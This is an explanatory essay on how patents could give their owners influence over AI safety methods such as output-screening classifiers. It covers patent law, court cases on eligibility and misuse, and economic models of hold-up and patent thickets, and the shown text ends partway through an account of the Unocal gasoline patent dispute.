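# Patents as a Means of Influence over Safety Technology, and the Arguments about Patent Abuse

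## What a patent lets its owner do, and what counts as an AI safety method

A patent is a government grant that lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor discloses the invention to the public, according to the US government's *What is a Patent*. The owner of a patent on a safeguard can charge rivals to use it, refuse to let them use it, or allow its use only on certain conditions. That power raises the question of when an owner is simply earning money from an invention and when the owner is influencing how a whole technology develops. The question has practical importance for artificial intelligence because people who want AI developed safely disagree about whether to patent the methods that make it safer.

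A patent only gives its owner the right to exclude others. It does not entitle the owner to make or sell anything, as the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains on its introductory page, *Patents*. A company that patents a better chatbot filter may therefore still need permission from the owner of an earlier patent on chatbot filters in general, and that owner would need the company's permission to use the improvement.

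Patents are also national. Calvin and Leung (2020) note in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that an owner cannot use one country's patent to sue over infringement in another. An American patent on a safety method does not stop a laboratory in Shenzhen from using that method in China.

Under 35 U.S.C. § 154, a US patent takes effect on the day it issues and usually ends 20 years after the filing date, so time spent in examination shortens the owner's exclusive period. US law restores some of that time when the patent office causes the delay. The owner must also pay maintenance fees to keep the patent in force. The fees that Calvin and Leung list for a large company in 2020 total $12,600 per patent, which is negligible for a big AI developer with one patent but would come to $630 million for one with 50,000.

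A patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define the invention, determine what its owner can stop others from doing. The accompanying description can run to dozens of pages, but the owner has no exclusive right to a feature that appears only there.

### One claim from filing to judgment

Take an invented example. A start-up builds a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, and places it between a chatbot and its users. In January 2027 the start-up files a patent application with this claim:

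> A method comprising: generating a draft answer with a language model; sending the draft answer to a separate classifier before the user sees it; computing, with the classifier, a score for the likelihood that the answer would help someone cause serious harm; and withholding the answer if the score exceeds a threshold.

The USPTO normally keeps the application confidential for about 18 months, so it publishes it around July 2028. A rival that built the same filter in the meantime may learn only then that someone else has applied to patent it.

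Meanwhile an examiner compares the claim with earlier technology. A first rejection is common, and the start-up can argue against it or narrow the claim. If the examiner rejects the claim again, the start-up can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's own tribunal, or request continued examination, according to the People's Law Library, a legal-information website.

Suppose the office grants the patent in January 2030 and it expires in January 2047. Some applicants wait much longer for a decision. The USPTO's *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) concerned an application dated January 2019 on a way of training AI models, and the application was still pending in September 2025. A patent granted that late may cover a technique that the industry has dropped, or one that every company already uses in its products.

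The start-up cannot stop anyone until the patent is granted. It may then be able to collect a reasonable royalty for use between publication and grant, under subsection (d) of the same section of the U.S. Code. The royalty is due only if the user had actual notice of the published application and the granted claim is substantially the same as the published one.

Once the patent is granted, a rival infringes if it performs every step of the claim without permission, even if its engineers have never heard of the start-up. The start-up can offer the rival a licence, which is permission to use the method, usually for payment. It can also sue, and a court that finds infringement awards damages and may add an injunction, an order to stop. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a US patent owner seeking an injunction must show, among other things, that money would not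 repair the harm and that the order would not damage the public interest. A judge might well hesitate to make a company switch off a working safety filter.

Now suppose the start-up had to narrow its claim to get it past the examiner, by adding that the classifier computes a fresh score after every word and halts the answer as soon as the score crosses the threshold. The rival can design around that claim by letting the chatbot finish, scoring the whole answer once, and then showing or withholding it. This omits one step of the claim, so the rival does not literally infringe. American courts sometimes extend a claim to trivial variations, but they seldom do so for an owner who added the missing words to win the patent. The rival's users wait a little longer for their answers, so the narrow patent's value to its owner is roughly the value of avoiding that delay.

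US courts have heard a case close to this example. Columbia University held patents on detecting malicious software by its behaviour. The main claim covered running at least part of a program in an "emulator", comparing a function call (the program's request to do something next) with a model of the calls the program normally makes, and flagging the call if it looked anomalous. The model had to combine models from different computers. Columbia sued the maker of Norton antivirus software in 2013. Dyk (2026) recounted the dispute in *Trustees of Columbia University v. Gen Digital Inc*, his opinion for the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals.

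Whether Norton infringed depended largely on the meaning of "emulator". Norton argued that it meant software that simulates a computer system, while Columbia argued for a looser definition, software that permits the monitoring and selective execution of a program. Columbia's own expert conceded that Norton's product could not simulate software, so there was no infringement under Norton's definition. The trial court chose Columbia's definition, and the jury awarded a royalty of $185.1 million. The jury also found the infringement wilful, and Dyk saw no error in that finding. A Norton representative had attended a 2004 workshop where one of the inventors discussed the research, and the two sides had discussed a licence in 2005, before either patent issued.

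The trial court then multiplied the award by 2.6, bringing it to the $481 million reported in Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court Overturns $481M Award to Columbia University Over Software Claim* (2026). The Federal Circuit vacated the judgment in March 2026. About half of the royalty, $94.0 million, came from sales to customers outside the United States. Those sales could not count because Norton's foreign customers received copies made and installed abroad, as IP Update's *Code, copies, and consequences* (2026) explains. The more serious setback for Columbia was a ruling that the claims covered an abstract idea. The court sent the case back for a decision on whether anything in the claims could still make them eligible for a patent, so their validity remained undecided some thirteen years after Columbia sued.

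### Novelty, obviousness and abstract ideas

The start-up probably would not get its broad claim in that form. An invention must be new, meaning that no single earlier publication or product contained every element of the claim. It must also be more than an obvious step for someone skilled in the field. Email providers have long used classifiers to score incoming messages and keep high-scoring ones out of the inbox. Doing the same with a chatbot's answers looks like a small step. Columbia lost some of its other claims because the Patent Trial and Appeal Board found them obvious.

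Under a separate rule, abstract ideas can't be patented. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about using a computer as the go-between in financial settlements, the Supreme Court set a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, the judge looks for an "inventive concept", meaning something significantly more than the idea carried out with conventional technology.

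The Federal Circuit applies this test strictly to AI. Its leading case, *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), concerned machine learning for scheduling television broadcasts and live events. Mondaq's *Not a Categorical Ban* recounts that one of the patents allowed for "any suitable machine learning technology". The court held that applying established methods to a new kind of data was not enough to pass. In July 2026, Lourie (2026) followed the same reasoning in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc*, which concerned a method that uses a neural network to judge from a phone picture how well a dental aligner fits. The patent owner stressed that one claim required training on more than 1,000 images of dental arches, but Lourie replied that training on particular data is "incident to the very nature of machine learning". Unlike *Recentive*, his opinion is nonprecedential, so it does not bind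 later panels.

The start-up's claim looks weak under these rulings. Dyk, following an earlier case, treated virus screening by itself as an abstract idea, and screening answers for danger would probably be treated the same way. After *Dental Monitoring*, adding "trained on 50,000 dangerous answers" would not make the claim patent-eligible.

A claim to a specific mechanism might be eligible. Dyk contrasted Columbia's claims with those in *Finjan v. Blue Coat* (2018), which survived because they required a new kind of file, a profile of what downloaded code might do, linked to the download so that other computers could read it. By analogy, the start-up could claim a classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer), which would avoid processing the text a second time. We can only guess how a court would treat that claim, but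 it would not cover a rival who screens the finished text with an ordinary classifier. The wording that makes an AI safety claim eligible also tends to make it easier to avoid, which limits how much control such a patent can give.

The USPTO has become more generous than the court on patent eligibility. Lyon's *USPTO Reaffirms Patent Eligibility for AI Innovations* describes the *Desjardins* application, which came from Google DeepMind, as being about training a model on new tasks while preserving its performance on earlier ones. In September 2025 a panel that included the office's director, John Squires, withdrew a rejection of the claims as an abstract idea. IPWatchdog's *Squires' Application of Section 101 in Ex parte Desjardins Bodes Well* (2025) quotes the panel as calling the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure "the traditional and appropriate tools to limit patent protection".

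That December the USPTO (2025) told examiners to consider an invention as a whole, including any technological improvement that the application describes. Under the accompanying memo, a claim must include the steps that produce the improvement but need not state the improvement itself. Glass and Keane (2026) report in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin* that in April 2026 the office encouraged applicants to submit stand-alone declarations with evidence that an invention improves technology.

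The USPTO's greater openness to AI patents has limits. Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) points out that *Desjardins* left an obviousness rejection in place. As an agency ruling, it also does not bind the courts. In *Even As USPTO Touts 'Open Door,' AI Faces Eligibility Hurdles* (Davis, 2026), lawyers say that AI applications have better prospects than before but that persuading the office can still be hard. The Supreme Court has shown little interest in settling the eligibility question. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Court had declined to hear two more eligibility cases.

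So for now the patent office may grant AI patents that a court would strike down. Such a patent stays in force until someone pays to challenge it, and in the United States even the winner normally bears its own legal costs. A small developer that receives a demand letter may therefore buy a licence even if it believes the patent is invalid.

### Secrecy, copyright and publication

A patent is only one way to protect a safety method, and often not the obvious one. The start-up could instead keep its filter as a trade secret, which the law would protect against theft and breach of confidence for as long as it stayed secret. Trade secret law would not stop a rival from using the same filter if it developed it independently, and the rival might patent it.

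Secrecy suits software that runs on a company's own servers, where outsiders cannot see it. This also makes a patent on such software hard to enforce, since the owner may never find out who is using the method. Secrecy harms safety in a way a patent does not, because other developers cannot learn from the method and outside researchers cannot check whether it works.

Copyright protects the code that the start-up's engineers wrote but not the underlying method, so a rival can write its own code to do the same job. Copyright still matters because developers release much AI software under open-source licences, which can carry conditions. Calvin and Leung describe how Facebook tried to license React, its popular programming library, on the condition that anyone who sued Facebook over patents would lose the right to use the software. Facebook dropped the plan after developers objected.

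The start-up could also publish a full description of the filter without filing for a patent, which lawyers call defensive publication. An ordinary conference paper is enough. The description becomes part of the prior art, the earlier public knowledge against which examiners test later applications, and should prevent anyone else from patenting the same filter. Others can still patent real improvements on it, and the start-up gives up any chance to charge for the method or set terms on its use. American law lets an inventor change course and file within a year of publishing, but many other countries allow no such delay.

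### What makes a method a safety method

An AI safety method is a technique meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Examples include the screening classifier, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in a model's output so that people can recognise it as machine-made. This definition depends on a method's purpose, which is a poor guide to what a patent covers because most of these methods also make a product better.

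In one common technique for refusal training, for example, people rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This can teach the model to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe, but also to follow instructions and write a usable summary. A business customer will pay for both. The start-up's classifier also has uses beyond preventing serious harm. With different training examples, it could keep swear words out of a children's app or a competitor's name out of a shop's chatbot. If the start-up's claim had said "unwanted" instead of "serious harm", it would have covered all of these uses.

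A patent written for another purpose can also cover a safety method. The DeepMind application addresses the problem that models forget old tasks when they learn new ones, and its description doesn't mention danger. But models also learn to refuse dangerous requests, and they can lose that behaviour in later training. If a developer used the DeepMind technique to preserve refusals, it would be a safety method, and any patent issued on the technique could cover that use. Columbia's claims were about antivirus software, but similar wording might cover a tool that watches an AI agent's function calls for odd behaviour.

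The term "safety patent" therefore has no sharp boundary. Two people counting such patents can reach very different totals and both be right, depending on whether they go by the stated purpose, the likely use or the wording of the claims. A company that promises to license its safety patents freely would also have to decide whether the promise extends to a rival who wants the filter only to keep competitors' names out of a chatbot.

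## How a patent could steer a technology: the economic theory

The most direct way for a patent owner to influence what other people build is to charge them for using the invention. If the start-up in the earlier example charges a royalty on its patented classifier for screening a chatbot's answers, the royalty adds to the cost of using the classifier, and a developer that finds the total too high will go without it. The start-up could also refuse to license the classifier to anyone, perhaps to keep it as a selling point for its own chatbot. Its rivals would then have to find another screening method or release their chatbots without one.

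A conditional licence, which permits some uses of an invention and forbids others, lets the owner influence how developers behave. The start-up could insist, for example, that anyone using the filter also lets outside auditors test the chatbot. Meeting such a condition costs the developer money, just as a royalty does. If the filter is worth $2 million to the developer, it will accept an audit costing $1.5 million only when the royalty is $0.5 million or less. So the owner can't impose conditions that cost the developer more than the invention is worth to it. Someone who hopes to impose strict safety terms would therefore have more leverage with a patent on a method that makes chatbots much cheaper to run than with a patent on a filter.

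Patents also affect developers that never take a licence. A company with many patents can respond to a patent lawsuit by countersuing, which is the purpose of defensive patenting. Two such companies may leave each other alone or sign a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents (Shapiro 2001, *Navigating the Patent Thicket*). A newcomer without patents has none to offer in exchange. Countersuing also does not deter a non-practising entity, a firm that earns its money by asserting patents, because it makes no products that a court could block.

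Patents influence research too. *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (Kitch, 1977) pointed out that once a patent issues, other firms have a reason to invent substitutes, even inferior ones, if using them costs less than the royalty. A high royalty on a good filter could therefore lead firms to develop several worse filters, or possibly a better one. The hope of a patent also draws researchers towards work they can patent, which might include a new kind of classifier but would not include a careful test of an old one.

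### What influence requires

A patent owner's power in practice depends partly on how hard the claims are to design around. If a developer can spend $100,000 to get the same result without infringing, it has little reason to pay $1 million for a licence.

The patent owner must also be able to find out who is using the method. A watermark leaves evidence in a model's output, but the owner of a training technique sees only other companies' finished models. Kitch contrasted technology with fishing, where competitors can see each other's boats, because a firm can use technical information without anyone else knowing.

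A patent that issues late, as one on the DeepMind technique would, is most powerful if developers have all built the technique into their products by then, and worthless if they have dropped it.

The owner needs patents in the countries where developers work, and usually has to choose those countries long before anyone knows whether the method will matter. It also needs enough money to sustain a lawsuit, which can last as long as Columbia's did against the maker of Norton.

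Finally, the court must be willing to order something the developer wants to avoid. This is especially important for conditional licences. If the court will order an infringer to pay a royalty but won't issue an injunction, a developer that dislikes the audit condition can ignore it and pay the royalty.

### What a developer will pay

Suppose a safety method is worth $6 million to a developer, in customers gained and scandals avoided, and costs $4 million to build in. Its total benefit to society, including the developer's share, is $30 million. The developer's net gain before any royalty is $2 million, so it will pay at most that much for a licence.

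If the owner asks for a $3 million royalty, the developer doesn't adopt the method, because it would lose $1 million by doing so. Society then loses $26 million, which is the $30 million benefit less the $4 million cost of building the method in. This figure excludes the royalty because it would only have moved money from the developer to the owner.

Now suppose there is a rival method that anyone may use for free. It is worth $5 million to the developer and also costs $4 million to build in, which leaves the developer $1 million ahead. The developer will pay at most $1 million for the patented method, because that is all it gains by choosing it over the rival.

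If the owner asks for more, the developer switches to the rival method, and the loss to society depends on how well that method protects other people. If the rival's total benefit is $20 million, the switch costs society $10 million, even though the two methods differ by only $1 million for the developer.

The developer's bargaining position is much weaker once it has built the patented method into its product, because it cannot recover the $4 million it spent doing so. Keeping the method is worth $6 million, while switching to the rival would mean spending another $4 million to get $5 million of value, a net gain of $1 million. The developer will therefore pay up to $5 million to avoid switching.

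| When the parties bargain | Developer's gain without a licence | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Before building, no rival method | $0 | $2 million |
| Before building, free rival method | $1 million | $1 million |
| After building, no rival method | $0 | $6 million |
| After building, free rival method | $1 million | $5 million |

Economists call it hold-up when a patent owner uses the developer's commitment to demand more than the developer would have paid before committing. In the example with a rival method, if the two sides split the gain from a deal evenly, the royalty is $0.5 million before the developer builds and $2.5 million afterwards. A developer that pays $2.5 million loses $0.5 million. It would have made $1 million with the free rival method, so choosing the patented one has cost it $1.5 million.

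At that stage the high royalty does society no direct harm, because the developer pays and keeps using the method. Harm can arise when developers foresee the high royalty and choose the weaker rival method or, where there is none, leave the safeguard out.

### Hold-up and weak patents

*Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) sets out the standard model of hold-up. It compares the royalty that the parties would negotiate under threat of an injunction with a benchmark, θ × B × V. Here V is the feature's value per unit over the next best alternative, B is the share of that gain that the patent owner can win by bargaining, and θ is the probability that a court would find the patent valid and infringed. If the feature is worth $1 per unit, the parties split the gain evenly, and the court has a 40 per cent chance of finding the patent valid and infringed, the benchmark is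 20 cents per unit.

Suppose that the user would fight the case and redesign its product only if it lost. Lemley and Shapiro show that the negotiated royalty then exceeds the benchmark by the fraction

C + L × (M − V) / V

where C is the cost of the redesign as a fraction of the feature's total value, M is the profit margin on each unit of the whole product, and L is the share of sales lost while the product is off the market. In their example the redesign costs 20 per cent of the feature's value, the margin is $10 and the user loses 10 per cent of its sales. The overcharge is 20 per cent plus 90 per cent, so the 20-cent royalty becomes 42 cents. Most of the increase comes from profits that have nothing to do with the patented feature.

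In the model, a patent holder can earn a royalty even on a feature no better than a free alternative, if the user has already built it in. With similar numbers, the royalty is 24 cents a unit. This result is awkward for a field with many doubtful patents.

Negotiating early helps a firm less than one might expect. A firm that designs around a patent from the start gives up the patented feature for certain, even though a court might have struck the patent down. If early talks help the firm at all, it still pays as though the patent were certain to be valid, which is twice the benchmark royalty for a patent with a 50 per cent chance of surviving in court. AI patents that the patent office grants but the Federal Circuit might reject are a good example of such uncertain patents.

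Economists and lawyers have disputed both the model and the remedy it implies, which is to make injunctions harder to get. *Holdup, Royalty Stacking, and the Presumption of Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement* (Sidak, 2008) objected that Lemley and Shapiro ignored how weaker injunctions might discourage future invention. *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?* (Elhauge, 2008) argued that the royalties predicted by hold-up models are often below the best rate for society. When the law professor John Golden argued that limits on injunctions would distort markets for innovation, Lemley and Shapiro answered in *Reply* (2007) that hold-up was the real distortion. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP funded their original article, and such companies are often defendants in patent suits.

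Much of this dispute is about what share of an invention's value its owner should receive. If owners deserve all of it rather than half, many apparent overcharges shrink or disappear. In the safety example, however, the owner overcharges either way, because the $2.5 million royalty after building is more than the method's entire $1 million advantage over its rival.

The model also fits some safety methods poorly. Lemley and Shapiro assume that a company using the patented technology must withdraw its product while redesigning it. But if a court orders a company to stop using a safety filter, the company may be able to switch the filter off and keep selling its chatbot. The patent owner can then threaten only what the filter is worth to the company, not the profits of the whole product. That limits the royalty, but if the talks fail, the chatbot's users and everyone else lose the filter's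 protection.

### Many owners or one

A product may infringe many patents at once. Shapiro calls a dense web of overlapping patents a patent thicket, and explains the harm it causes using a problem that the French economist Antoine Cournot studied in 1838, in which brass makers need copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Each monopolist sets its price ignoring the sales the other would lose, so brass costs more than if one company sold both metals, and the two monopolists together earn less than that company would. In Shapiro's version for patents, N separate owners produce markups N times the monopoly level.

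In the safety example, adoption can fail even when each owner asks for a modest royalty. Suppose two companies each own a patent that the method needs, no rival method is available, and each company asks for $1.5 million. Either royalty alone would be within the developer's limit of $2 million, but together they come to $3 million, so the developer doesn't adopt the method and neither owner gets anything. A single owner of both patents would have a strong incentive to ask for less than $2 million in total.

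In a 1998 article on biomedical research, the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg called this kind of underuse a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which people use a resource too little because so many owners can each refuse permission. The term reverses the tragedy of the commons, in which people overfish a lake, for example, because nobody can keep anyone out.

David (2011), in *Mitigating 'anticommons' harms to research in science and technology*, distinguishes the cost of high royalties from the costs of finding the relevant patents and negotiating with their owners. A small safety laboratory could face the search and negotiation costs even if every owner were willing to license for free.

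Patent owners can reduce the problem by cooperating. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together on common terms. Shapiro's theory implies that such a package should cost users less than separate licences. But he thought private companies could do little about hold-up without changes to the patent system.

How often thickets do serious damage is disputed. A reply to Heller and Eisenberg, which the Cato Institute published six years later, called the extent of the anticommons "highly disputed" for intellectual property. *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory* (Hartline and Barblan, 2016) argues that the predicted harms never appeared in smartphones.

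If divided ownership causes the trouble, putting a whole field under one owner might fix it, and Kitch held a view close to this. He called an opportunity to develop a known technical possibility a "prospect", and compared patents to mining claims in the American West. A prospector could claim a site after finding minerals on the surface, before anyone knew whether a mine there would be profitable. Inventors likewise often get patents long before they have a useful product. Kitch dated the first patentable version of xerography, the process behind photocopiers, to 1937 and the first commercial product to 1950.

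Kitch argued that an early patent with broad claims lets its owner organise later work on the invention. Other firms will not spend much on improving the invention without making a deal with the owner. The owner can therefore prevent them from repeating one another's experiments and make sure they share results. The owner can also invest in development without fear that competitors will copy what it learns. If the theory applies to AI safety, a company with a broad patent on output filters could coordinate research on all of them.

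Merges and Nelson, in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope*, replied in 1990 that rivalry usually works better, despite the duplicated effort. A company that controls a field is under less pressure to improve its technology, and a company that has mastered one approach finds it hard to pay attention to others. Nobody knows in advance which improvements are possible, so they thought it better to "let a variety of minds try".

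The patent owner in Kitch's theory could in principle involve other researchers through licences, but Merges and Nelson cited evidence that such deals are expensive, especially when the owner tailors the terms to each licensee. They found no case in which the owner of a broad patent had used tailored licences effectively to coordinate other people's research. This counts heavily against Kitch's theory as a description of what owners do. It should also concern anyone who wants to write different safety conditions into licences for different AI developers.

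Their historical evidence includes Thomas Edison's patent on the carbon-filament lamp. After a court upheld it in 1891, Edison's company obtained injunctions that shut down several competitors, and its market share grew from 40 to 75 per cent. The number of firms entering the industry fell from 26 in 1892 to 8 in 1894, the patent's last year. Improvement in lamp design slowed, then picked up after the patent expired. In arc lighting, where another company failed to enforce a broad patent, at one point nearly fifty firms were making equipment.

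This evidence is only suggestive. Edison had turned to other problems, and his company had been losing ground since about 1886, well before the ruling. Merges and Nelson accept that their cases may not be representative.

Merges and Nelson were most concerned about what they called cumulative technologies, such as aircraft and computers, in which each advance builds on earlier ones. A broad patent does less damage to a stand-alone invention like the safety razor. AI safety methods look cumulative, since developers combine refusal training with screening classifiers and then improve both. A valid patent on all screening of chatbot answers would therefore be a serious matter. But American courts would probably reject one as an abstract idea, so both Kitch's hopes and Merges and Nelson's fears are somewhat remote for now. A collection of narrow patents of doubtful validity is more likely, and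 the theories of thickets and hold-up are a better guide to that situation.

Cooter and Hacohen (2020), in *Progress in the Useful Arts*, propose making patent protection strong against people who use an invention to produce or consume, and weak against people who use it to innovate further. Researchers could then study and improve a patented filter freely. Commercial developers would still have to pay, and a royalty on a safety method can do the most harm when it is charged to them.

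### Benefits to people who do not pay

Most of the benefit from a better spreadsheet goes to the people who buy it. If a royalty deters a developer that would have gained $2 million from an ordinary invention like this, and nobody else is affected, society loses $2 million. In the safety example, the same decision costs society $26 million, because it also removes $24 million in benefits to people outside the bargain, such as those an attack would hurt without the method. Economists call this benefit to outsiders a positive externality. Neither the patent owner nor the developer has a financial reason to consider it when they negotiate the royalty.

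The same gap distorts the reward for inventing. Kitch quotes the economist Arthur Pigou's view that patent laws aim to bring private and social returns closer together. A patent does this by letting the inventor charge users, but not bystanders who benefit. The owner's income therefore depends on what developers want from a safety method. A filter that prevents embarrassing headlines may earn more than one that prevents a rare disaster, even if the second is far more valuable to society.

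A developer would turn down even a free licence if the method were worth only $3 million to it and cost $4 million to build in. A subsidy, a legal requirement or the threat of liability would have to make up the $1 million difference. A royalty changes the outcome only for developers that would adopt the method if the licence were free but not at the owner's price.

A regulator that names one patented method in a rule can give the patent's owner far more power than the patent alone would. Suppose a chatbot earns its developer $50 million, and a new law forbids selling it without the patented method. Before building anything, the developer would now pay up to $52 million for a licence, which is the $50 million it would otherwise lose plus the method's own gain of $2 million. If the law instead accepted any adequate method, including the free rival, competition would remain and the limit would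 drop back to $1 million.

### What a ban on patents could lose

The example so far assumes that the safety method already exists, so any royalty looks like only an obstacle. Suppose instead that inventing it takes $8 million of research and that ten developers could use it, each with the original figures and no rival method. If anyone may copy it, the inventor earns nothing from licences. With a patent, the inventor could collect up to $20 million, or $10 million if it split the gains evenly with the developers, so the research would pay. If nobody else would have done the research, a ban on patenting safety methods would cost society $252 million, which is $26 million for each of the ten developers, minus the $8 million spent on research.

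The loss could also be zero. A developer that would itself gain $2 million from using the method would spend $1.5 million to invent it even without a patent. A ban would then remove the risk of a royalty that deters other developers, without preventing the invention. Universities, charities and governments also pay for research without expecting royalties.

If the method cost $50 million to invent, society would still come out $210 million ahead, but the inventor could not recover that cost from $20 million in royalties. In this example, a patent changes a developer's decision about whether to do the research only when the research costs between $2 million and $20 million.

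Gallini (2002), in *The Economics of Patents*, reports estimates from European patent renewals that patent protection is worth, on average across fields of technology, 15 to 25 per cent of related research spending. She also cites surveys suggesting that inventors rely on other ways to profit from their work. These figures long predate today's AI industry, but they suggest that a ban would remove a modest part of the reward for a typical invention.

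A patent would matter more to an inventor that has no product of its own. A large AI company could use the filter in its own chatbot without needing to sell it, but without a patent the start-up would have to sell it as a secret. Kitch pointed out that a buyer can't judge a secret without learning it, and that the seller endangers the secret by revealing it. A patent lets the two sides discuss the invention more safely. Of 45 technology licences in a study that Kitch cites, only 8 relied on trade secrets alone.

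## Where courts and regulators separate profit from abuse

The start-up with the chatbot filter might set a high price or strict terms to make money or to gain a say in how chatbots develop. American judges rarely try to find out the owner's motive. They look at whether the owner lied, conspired with a rival, or demanded something the patent does not cover.

### Leaving an invention unused

The leading case on unused patents, *Continental Paper Bag v. Eastern Paper Bag* (1908), concerned a machine for folding the bottoms of paper bags. Eastern owned the patent but had never used the machine commercially. It sued Continental, whose own machine was a commercial success. Continental argued that no court should issue an injunction to protect an invention that its owner had kept idle for years. It said Eastern had done so because running its old machines made more money than paying for new ones.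 The trial court had counted Eastern among the manufacturers who collect patents to shut out competitors.

The U.S. Supreme Court was willing to accept all this and still ruled for Eastern in the *Paper Bag Patent Case*. It treated the exclusion of competitors as the essence of a patent and said that any owner of property may use it or leave it unused "without question of motive". The Court added that some other countries penalised non-use and that Congress, which must have known this, had chosen a different policy.

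The ruling is weaker authority for the owner of an unused safety method that has no good substitute. Nobody had claimed that paper bags had become scarce or expensive, and at worst Eastern's customers got somewhat inferior bags. The Court also left open whether a judge might refuse an injunction in the public interest, and Justice Harlan, dissenting, would have refused one in this case.

### Reaching beyond the claims

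In 1896, in a case about machines for fastening buttons to shoes, a federal appeals court accepted the argument that a patent owner who may withhold an invention altogether may also license it on any terms. The Supreme Court later adopted that argument but reversed itself in *Motion Picture Patents* (1917), holding that the owner of a patent on a film projector could not require people to show only certain films on it. In *Carbice* (1931), the Court said that the owner of a patent on a package cooled with dry ice could forbid others to make the package, but could not use the patent to stop a competitor from selling ordinary dry ice.

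In *Morton Salt v. Suppiger* (1942), the Supreme Court turned these rulings into the defence called patent misuse. Morton leased canneries a patented machine that dropped salt tablets into cans, on condition that they buy the tablets from its subsidiary. When Morton sued Suppiger over a competing machine, the Court refused to enforce the patent, whether or not the condition had harmed Suppiger. An owner guilty of misuse cannot enforce its patent against anyone until it has abandoned the practice and the effects have worn off. The penalty is severe because even an infringer unharmed by the misuse gets to use the invention.

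Congress narrowed the patent misuse defence in 1988. Tying a patented product to an unpatented one is now misuse only if the patent owner has market power, meaning roughly that its customers have no good alternative. In *Illinois Tool Works v. Independent Ink* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that a patent does not by itself prove market power.

A patent owner can also overreach by charging royalties for use of an invention after its patent expires. Stephen Kimble patented a toy glove that shoots foam string like Spider-Man's web, and in a settlement Marvel bought the patent for about $500,000 plus a royalty of 3 per cent of sales with no end date. Marvel later discovered a 1964 precedent that forbids such post-expiry royalties. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept that rule by six votes to three, largely out of respect for precedent.

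The rule is fairly easy to work around. The parties can spread payment for use during the patent's term over later years, or attach a royalty to something other than the patent, such as a trade secret. If the start-up's patent expires in January 2047, the start-up cannot charge for using the filter in February, but it can still collect instalments on a debt for use in 2046.

*Princo v. ITC* (2010) shows how narrow patent misuse has become. Philips and Sony developed the recordable compact disc together. Each had its own way of encoding position information in the disc's groove, and they chose Philips's for the standard. Philips later accused Princo, a disc maker, of infringement. Princo alleged that Philips and Sony had agreed to keep Sony's method from competing. The Federal Circuit held that such an agreement, even if it existed, was not misuse of the patents Philips was enforcing, because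 Philips had not used those patents to impose the agreement on Princo. The court also saw no proof that Sony's method would have become a serious competitor.

Judge Dyk, who wrote the Columbia opinion sixteen years later, dissented. The majority did not rule that such an agreement is legal, and it might still violate antitrust law. So if two AI companies agreed to shelve one of two watermarking methods, a developer sued over the other method could not use the agreement as a defense, and someone would have to challenge it in an antitrust case.

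### When a court will order an infringer to stop

MercExchange owned a patent on a way of running an online marketplace and sued eBay after licensing talks failed. A jury found infringement. The trial judge refused an injunction, partly because MercExchange was willing to license its patents and did not use them itself. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision, applying its general rule that a winning patent owner gets an injunction except in exceptional circumstances.

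In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a patent owner seeking an injunction must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money is inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction and that the public interest would not suffer. The Court also held that a judge cannot refuse an injunction merely because the owner licenses its inventions instead of making products, noting that some owners, such as university researchers and independent inventors, might reasonably prefer to license.

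Justice Kennedy, joined by three others, wrote that some firms use patents mainly to collect fees, and that the threat of an injunction can give them undue leverage when the invention is a small part of a product. Lemley and Shapiro modelled this hold-up problem a year later. Kennedy's opinion was the closest any of the justices came to judging a patent owner by its business model.

Courts had occasionally decided such cases on public safety grounds long before. In 1934 a federal appeals court let Milwaukee keep running a sewage plant that infringed a patent, because closing it would have sent raw sewage into Lake Michigan. The same reasoning would let a chatbot company keep using a working filter that infringes a patent, but a patent owner trying to enforce an audit condition could argue that the public is safer if unaudited chatbots stay off the market. No court seems to have ruled on an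 argument like that for an AI system.

### Unocal and California's gasoline

The best-known American case of alleged patent abuse against a public regulator concerned cleaner gasoline. In 1988 California's legislature told the California Air Resources Board (CARB) to reduce car emissions cost-effectively. CARB did no research of its own for the resulting fuel standards and relied on what industry gave it. The oil company Unocal supplied some of the most important results. The Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company, *In the Matter of Union Oil Company of California* (2003), gives the fullest account of the allegations.

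In 1990 Unocal's scientists tested how the properties of gasoline affect exhaust emissions. One of the most important properties was T50, the temperature at which half of the fuel has evaporated. Unocal filed a patent application on 13 December 1990. According to the complaint, its managers and employees discussed how much the company could earn if CARB's rules overlapped with its patent claims.

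At a workshop on 11 June 1991, CARB's staff proposed limits that did not include one for T50. Nine days later Unocal presented its results to the staff. It had decided not to mention its patent application. On 1 July it gave CARB its equations for predicting emissions, asked CARB to keep them confidential, and offered to consider publishing them if CARB adopted its approach. On 27 August it wrote that it now considered the data "non-proprietary" and available to the public. CARB used the equations to set a T50 limit. The rules it adopted on 22 November covered eight properties of gasoline, five of which appeared in Unocal's pending claims.

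The first patent was issued in February 1994, and Unocal announced it in January 1995, shortly before the rules took effect. By then, refiners had spent billions of dollars converting their plants. This fits economists' description of hold-up, except that a regulation had committed the refiners to the technology.

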